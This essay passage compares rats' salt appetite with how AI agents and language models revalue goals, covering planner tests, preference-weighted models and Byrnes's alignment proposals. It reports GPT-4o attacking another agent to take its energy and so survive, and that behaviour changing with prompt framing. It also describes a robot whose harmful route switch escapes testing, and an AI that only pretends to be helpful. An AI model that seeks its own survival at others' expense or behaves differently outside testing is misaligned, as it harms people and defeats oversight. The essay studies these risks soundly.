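A network might still have developed its own evaluator during training, and language models show hints of something like one. For *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers generated 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to fit a hidden rule, such as including a metaphor, and the user replies only with +1 or −1. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the feedback changed, and found a direction in that activity that tracks whether the model's current approach is working.

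A direction that tracks success may still not score outcomes as an evaluator would. An evaluator should give the same outcome the same score as long as its current needs stay the same, however that outcome came about. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examined a direction that tracks success before and after reinforcement learning in a maze. After training, the direction predicted future reward much better, and shifting the model's activity along it changed more actions than equally large shifts in unrelated directions. But its reading still depended on the history behind an outcome. Removing the direction changed individual actions, but the difference between the model's responses to good and bad outcomes stayed about the same. The direction therefore affects what the model does, but it doesn't seem to score outcomes as the rat's evaluator does.

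### Machines that still score outcomes when they act

Some agents still receive reward after release and can acquire new values in use. But an ordinary TD learner has to experience an outcome in the new circumstances before its estimate changes. It resembles the rats that had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they would favour the action that produced it. People monitoring such an agent would usually see its preferences shift over several experiences.

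Agents that plan with a learned model come closer to the salt-seeking rats, since they could in principle work out the consequences of a change without experiencing each one. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, using a design adapted from neuroscience. An agent can finish at either of two places. At first, the reward is 4 at the first place and 2 at the second, so the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The experimenters then reduce the first reward to 1 and train the agent only in a small area around that place, which it cannot leave without ending the episode. A good planner should conclude that the second place is now the better destination from anywhere outside that area.

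Three simple planners did equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. That planner kept recalculating the values of places chosen at random, so the drop in value spread to places it had not revisited. The second recalculated only the value of the place it was in. The third predicted two steps ahead, assuming it would behave as it had before. These two mostly moved back and forth and received no reward, while an agent with no model kept going to the first place and received a reward of 1.

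PlaNet and DreamerV2, two larger systems that learn a model from images, also adapted poorly. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) had already found that DeepMind's MuZero fell well short of ideal planning on a simple task. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that PlaNet and DreamerV2 did adapt once the researchers changed which past experiences to keep for training, so the problem is not inherent to such systems. All three systems date from 2020 or earlier, so newer planners may do better.

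This test is also easier than the rats' test, because the agent experiences the lower reward directly. The rats had to know that salt was good without ever having experienced it as good. Byrnes argued in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) that reinforcement learning could not explain this. In the comments, the AI researcher Adam Gleave objected that existing planners should be able to solve a toy version of the task. Byrnes replied that a planner that learns about reward only from the rewards it has received has no basis for concluding that salt has become good. Gleave agreed, but said that most planners he had seen could evaluate the reward function in any situation they simulated.

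The argument about machines is strongest for a planner that can consult its reward function in this way. If the function takes the agent's internal state as an input, the planner will revalue everything it can foresee as soon as that state changes. Byrnes doubts that brains work like this, because an animal's reward depends on hormones and thousands of pain receptors, which the brain cannot run on an imagined situation. A machine's reward function is often a program, so a designer can easily make it available to the planner.

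Other designers build the changing state into the agent. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents observe their own internal condition and receive reward for bringing it closer to a set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions agents made of sub-agents that each learn about one need and compete to choose the next action. But sensing a need is not enough for an agent to reverse its preferences immediately. An agent with a single policy has to rely on generalization when a need reaches a level it has never experienced, whereas one that keeps separate values, as in Reward Bases, can reverse its preferences at once.

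### A reversal that tests would miss

Suppose a delivery robot has learned, for each of two routes, how many parcels it can expect to deliver and how many units of charge it can expect to pick up. It adds the two numbers, giving parcels a weight of 1 and charge a weight that rises as its battery runs down.

| | North route | South route |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 8 | 3 |
| Charge | 1 | 6 |
| Total with a weight of 0.2 on charge | 8.2 | 4.2 |
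| Total with a weight of 0.9 on charge | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Total with a weight of 2 on charge | 10 | 15 |

The testers keep the battery nearly full, so the weight on charge stays at 0.2 and the robot takes the north route in all thousand trials. One day in use, the battery runs low, the weight rises to 2, and the robot takes the south route, where the charging point is in an ambulance bay. The robot has learned nothing since it passed its tests, and its estimates are unchanged.

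The tests would have missed both the switch and everything the robot does on the south route. More tests with a full battery would not have helped, nor would a few with a somewhat lower battery, since the robot still goes north at a weight of 0.9. A robot that had stored only the totals 8.2 and 4.2 would have passed the same tests and never switched. But someone who could read the separate estimates could predict the switch without any tests. The routes are equally good when 8 + m = 3 + 6m, so the robot switches to the south route once the weight m exceeds 1.

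Charging need never have been rewarded. If electricity was expensive during training and the weight on charge was −0.5, the south route was worth 3 − 3 = 0, and charging had only ever lowered a route's value. Raising the weight to 2 would still make the south route the better one. This parallels the salt lever case, in a machine that would be easy to build.

Language models can also have adjustable weights on different objectives. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". For that instruction, the training reward was 0.8 times a harmlessness score plus 0.2 times a helpfulness score. The percentages varied between prompts during training. Users can then change the balance without retraining the model.

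How well this worked depended on which weights the model was trained on. Training on fairly even weights was enough for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness. For humour against helpfulness, it produced a much narrower range of trade-offs, and the model needed more training near the extremes. Lee and colleagues therefore added an adversary that kept shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performed worst. Testers could similarly search for the weights under which an agent behaves worst, since a fixed sample may not include them.

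### Could designers give a machine something like a salt appetite?

Byrnes was interested in the rats mainly as an example of how to give a learning system a goal. Evolution could not have built in a rule about metal levers, because a rat learns only from its own experience that a lever signals salt. In 2020 he proposed that part of the brain uses the taste of salt as a teaching signal and learns which activity elsewhere in the brain precedes that taste. In his account, the same activity occurs when the rat expects or remembers salt, and an innate circuit can then respond to it according to the body's need for sodium. The goal therefore applies to whatever the rat has learned to associate with salt, and the rat needs no further trial and error when it becomes short of sodium.

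He suggested that programmers of a brain-like AI could do something similar. An automated interpretability module would learn which internal activity goes with some labelled property and reward the system for thinking about the right things.

A system rewarded for expecting salt might just sit and think about salt. After commenters questioned this part of the post, Byrnes proposed that the reward depends on changes in the expectation. If the expectation rises from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1, the rat receives 0.6 and then 0.4. If the expectation then falls back to 0, the rat loses 1, so daydreaming produces no net reward. He later decided that this was probably not what happened at the lever, although it might be right elsewhere.

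Byrnes has since withdrawn *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. In a 2024 notice at the top, he warns of "lots of mistakes and confusions" and refers readers to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. The newer post keeps the central idea that innate circuits respond to learned predictions, but adds that most of these predictions fade quickly with time and distance. A machine built on the same plan might therefore be motivated by its goal only when the goal was close, much as the inexperienced thirsty rats pressed the sugar-water lever no more often than they pulled the food chain.

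Some readers of the original post were less impressed by the rats' behavior. Kevin Lacker pointed out that evolution installs many goals before an animal has any relevant experience, and that babies look for a nipple without having encountered one. Another commenter replied that nipples, unlike levers that produce salt water, existed throughout our evolution. This reply seems right, because a designer who wants a machine to pursue something new to it needs more than a reflex.

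The most popular reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Byrnes had written that the genome was "trying" to make rats seek salt when they lacked it, and had succeeded. Yudkowsky objected that evolution selected only for passing on genes, a concept rats do not have. They ended up with complicated machinery that, among other things, makes some states they have never experienced attractive. He argued that seeking salt looks like a simple goal to us only because we have much the same machinery. On this view, the rats are a warning, since a very simple criterion produced drives that nobody could have predicted from it.

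Byrnes replied that they had different kinds of AI in mind. Yudkowsky's objection applies if training shapes a whole system from outside, as evolution shaped the whole brain. Byrnes was imagining programmers who write a learning algorithm and, like the genome, also specify separate circuits to steer it. Both seem right about the case they describe. Today's language models are closer to Yudkowsky's case, because training adjusts all their weights together and nobody writes a steering circuit by hand.

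A later commenter, azsantosk, partly agreed with both sides. If the genome is like code, azsantosk argued, its ability to steer a learning brain towards salt is encouraging. But evolution never gave animals the goal of reproductive success itself, which suggests that abstract goals are hard to install even when they are simple. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought the interpretability module was basically a form of relaxed adversarial training, the approach he favoured. In that approach, an overseer looks inside a system for signs that it would behave unacceptably in situations nobody can fully construct.

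The most serious obstacle to applying the salt findings to machines is that salt has its own sensor. Taste cells send the brain a direct signal when there is salt on the tongue, which gives the learning circuit reliable feedback. No comparable sensor detects whether a machine has done what a person intended. When asked about sexual attraction, Byrnes acknowledged that the brain has no direct signal for it either and must first compute an approximate one from innate cues.

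Byrnes addresses the problem in a later post, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. The plan is to find the activity that represents "human flourishing" inside an AI and set its value very high. One could look for whatever becomes active when a person in a video says those words, but that activity might represent only a person saying the words. A goal such as being sincerely helpful is even harder to find, because one would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and an AI that was only pretending might behave the same way. Byrnes proposes further checks on what the activity represents, and says he does not know whether the plan would turn out well.

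A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment* argued that nobody can value what they cannot perceive. Someone who knows the moon only as a white circle overhead will be content to protect a paper circle taped to the ceiling. Even the rat's salt sensor can be fooled by a substitute, since sodium-deficient rats will drink lithium. A dedicated channel attaches a goal to whatever it detects, and we do not yet have a channel for human intentions that is even as good as the rat's salt sensor.

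### Does a prompt act like a bodily need?

A prompt can change what a language model does immediately, without altering the model's weights, much as a lack of sodium changes what a rat does. The model trained by Lee and colleagues comes closest to the rats, because the percentages in its prompt set how much each outcome counts. But it had received reward under many different percentages, whereas the rats had never lacked salt before. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that weightings stated in a prompt may give only limited control, and that their effect can depend on their wording.

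In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models something more like hunger. Each model controlled a character on a grid that lost energy at every step and died when its energy reached zero. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the model to survive. In one test, two characters with 20 units of energy each stood next to each other, and there was no food. Either could attack the other and take its energy.

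OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of them. In another test, GPT-4o always fetched a treasure when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 fetched it every time on both paths. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so the exact rates mean little.

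The stated energy level evidently affected these models, but not in the way a need affects a rat. When Masumori and Ikegami described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell to 16.7 per cent, even though the character's energy was just as low. A rat's shortage of sodium does not depend on how anyone describes it. The opposite reactions of GPT-4o and Claude also suggest that the number had no fixed effect on what was good for the character. Each model had to interpret it, presumably using what it had learned about hungry people, fictional robots and helpful assistants.

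Language models may not learn about bodies very accurately from text. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compared how people and language models relate beauty and arousal to bodily sensations. The models differed substantially even from the average of many people's responses, which suggests that some knowledge of bodily feeling is hard to acquire from language alone.

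A prompt also differs from a bodily need in how long it lasts and how much it can change. A rat stops wanting salt once it has drunk enough, but an instruction to care about salt stays in the context until somebody removes it. A prompt can also change any of a model's aims, including those its developers most wanted to keep fixed, whereas a lack of sodium changes little besides the value of salt. Prompts are more like needs in agents that work for a long time and keep notes, because what these agents do changes their context.

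Despite these differences, prompts create the same problem for testers as the robot's battery. Someone who had tested GPT-4o only with the word "game" in its instructions would have seen an attack in about one trial in six, and would have had little reason to expect five in six under different instructions.
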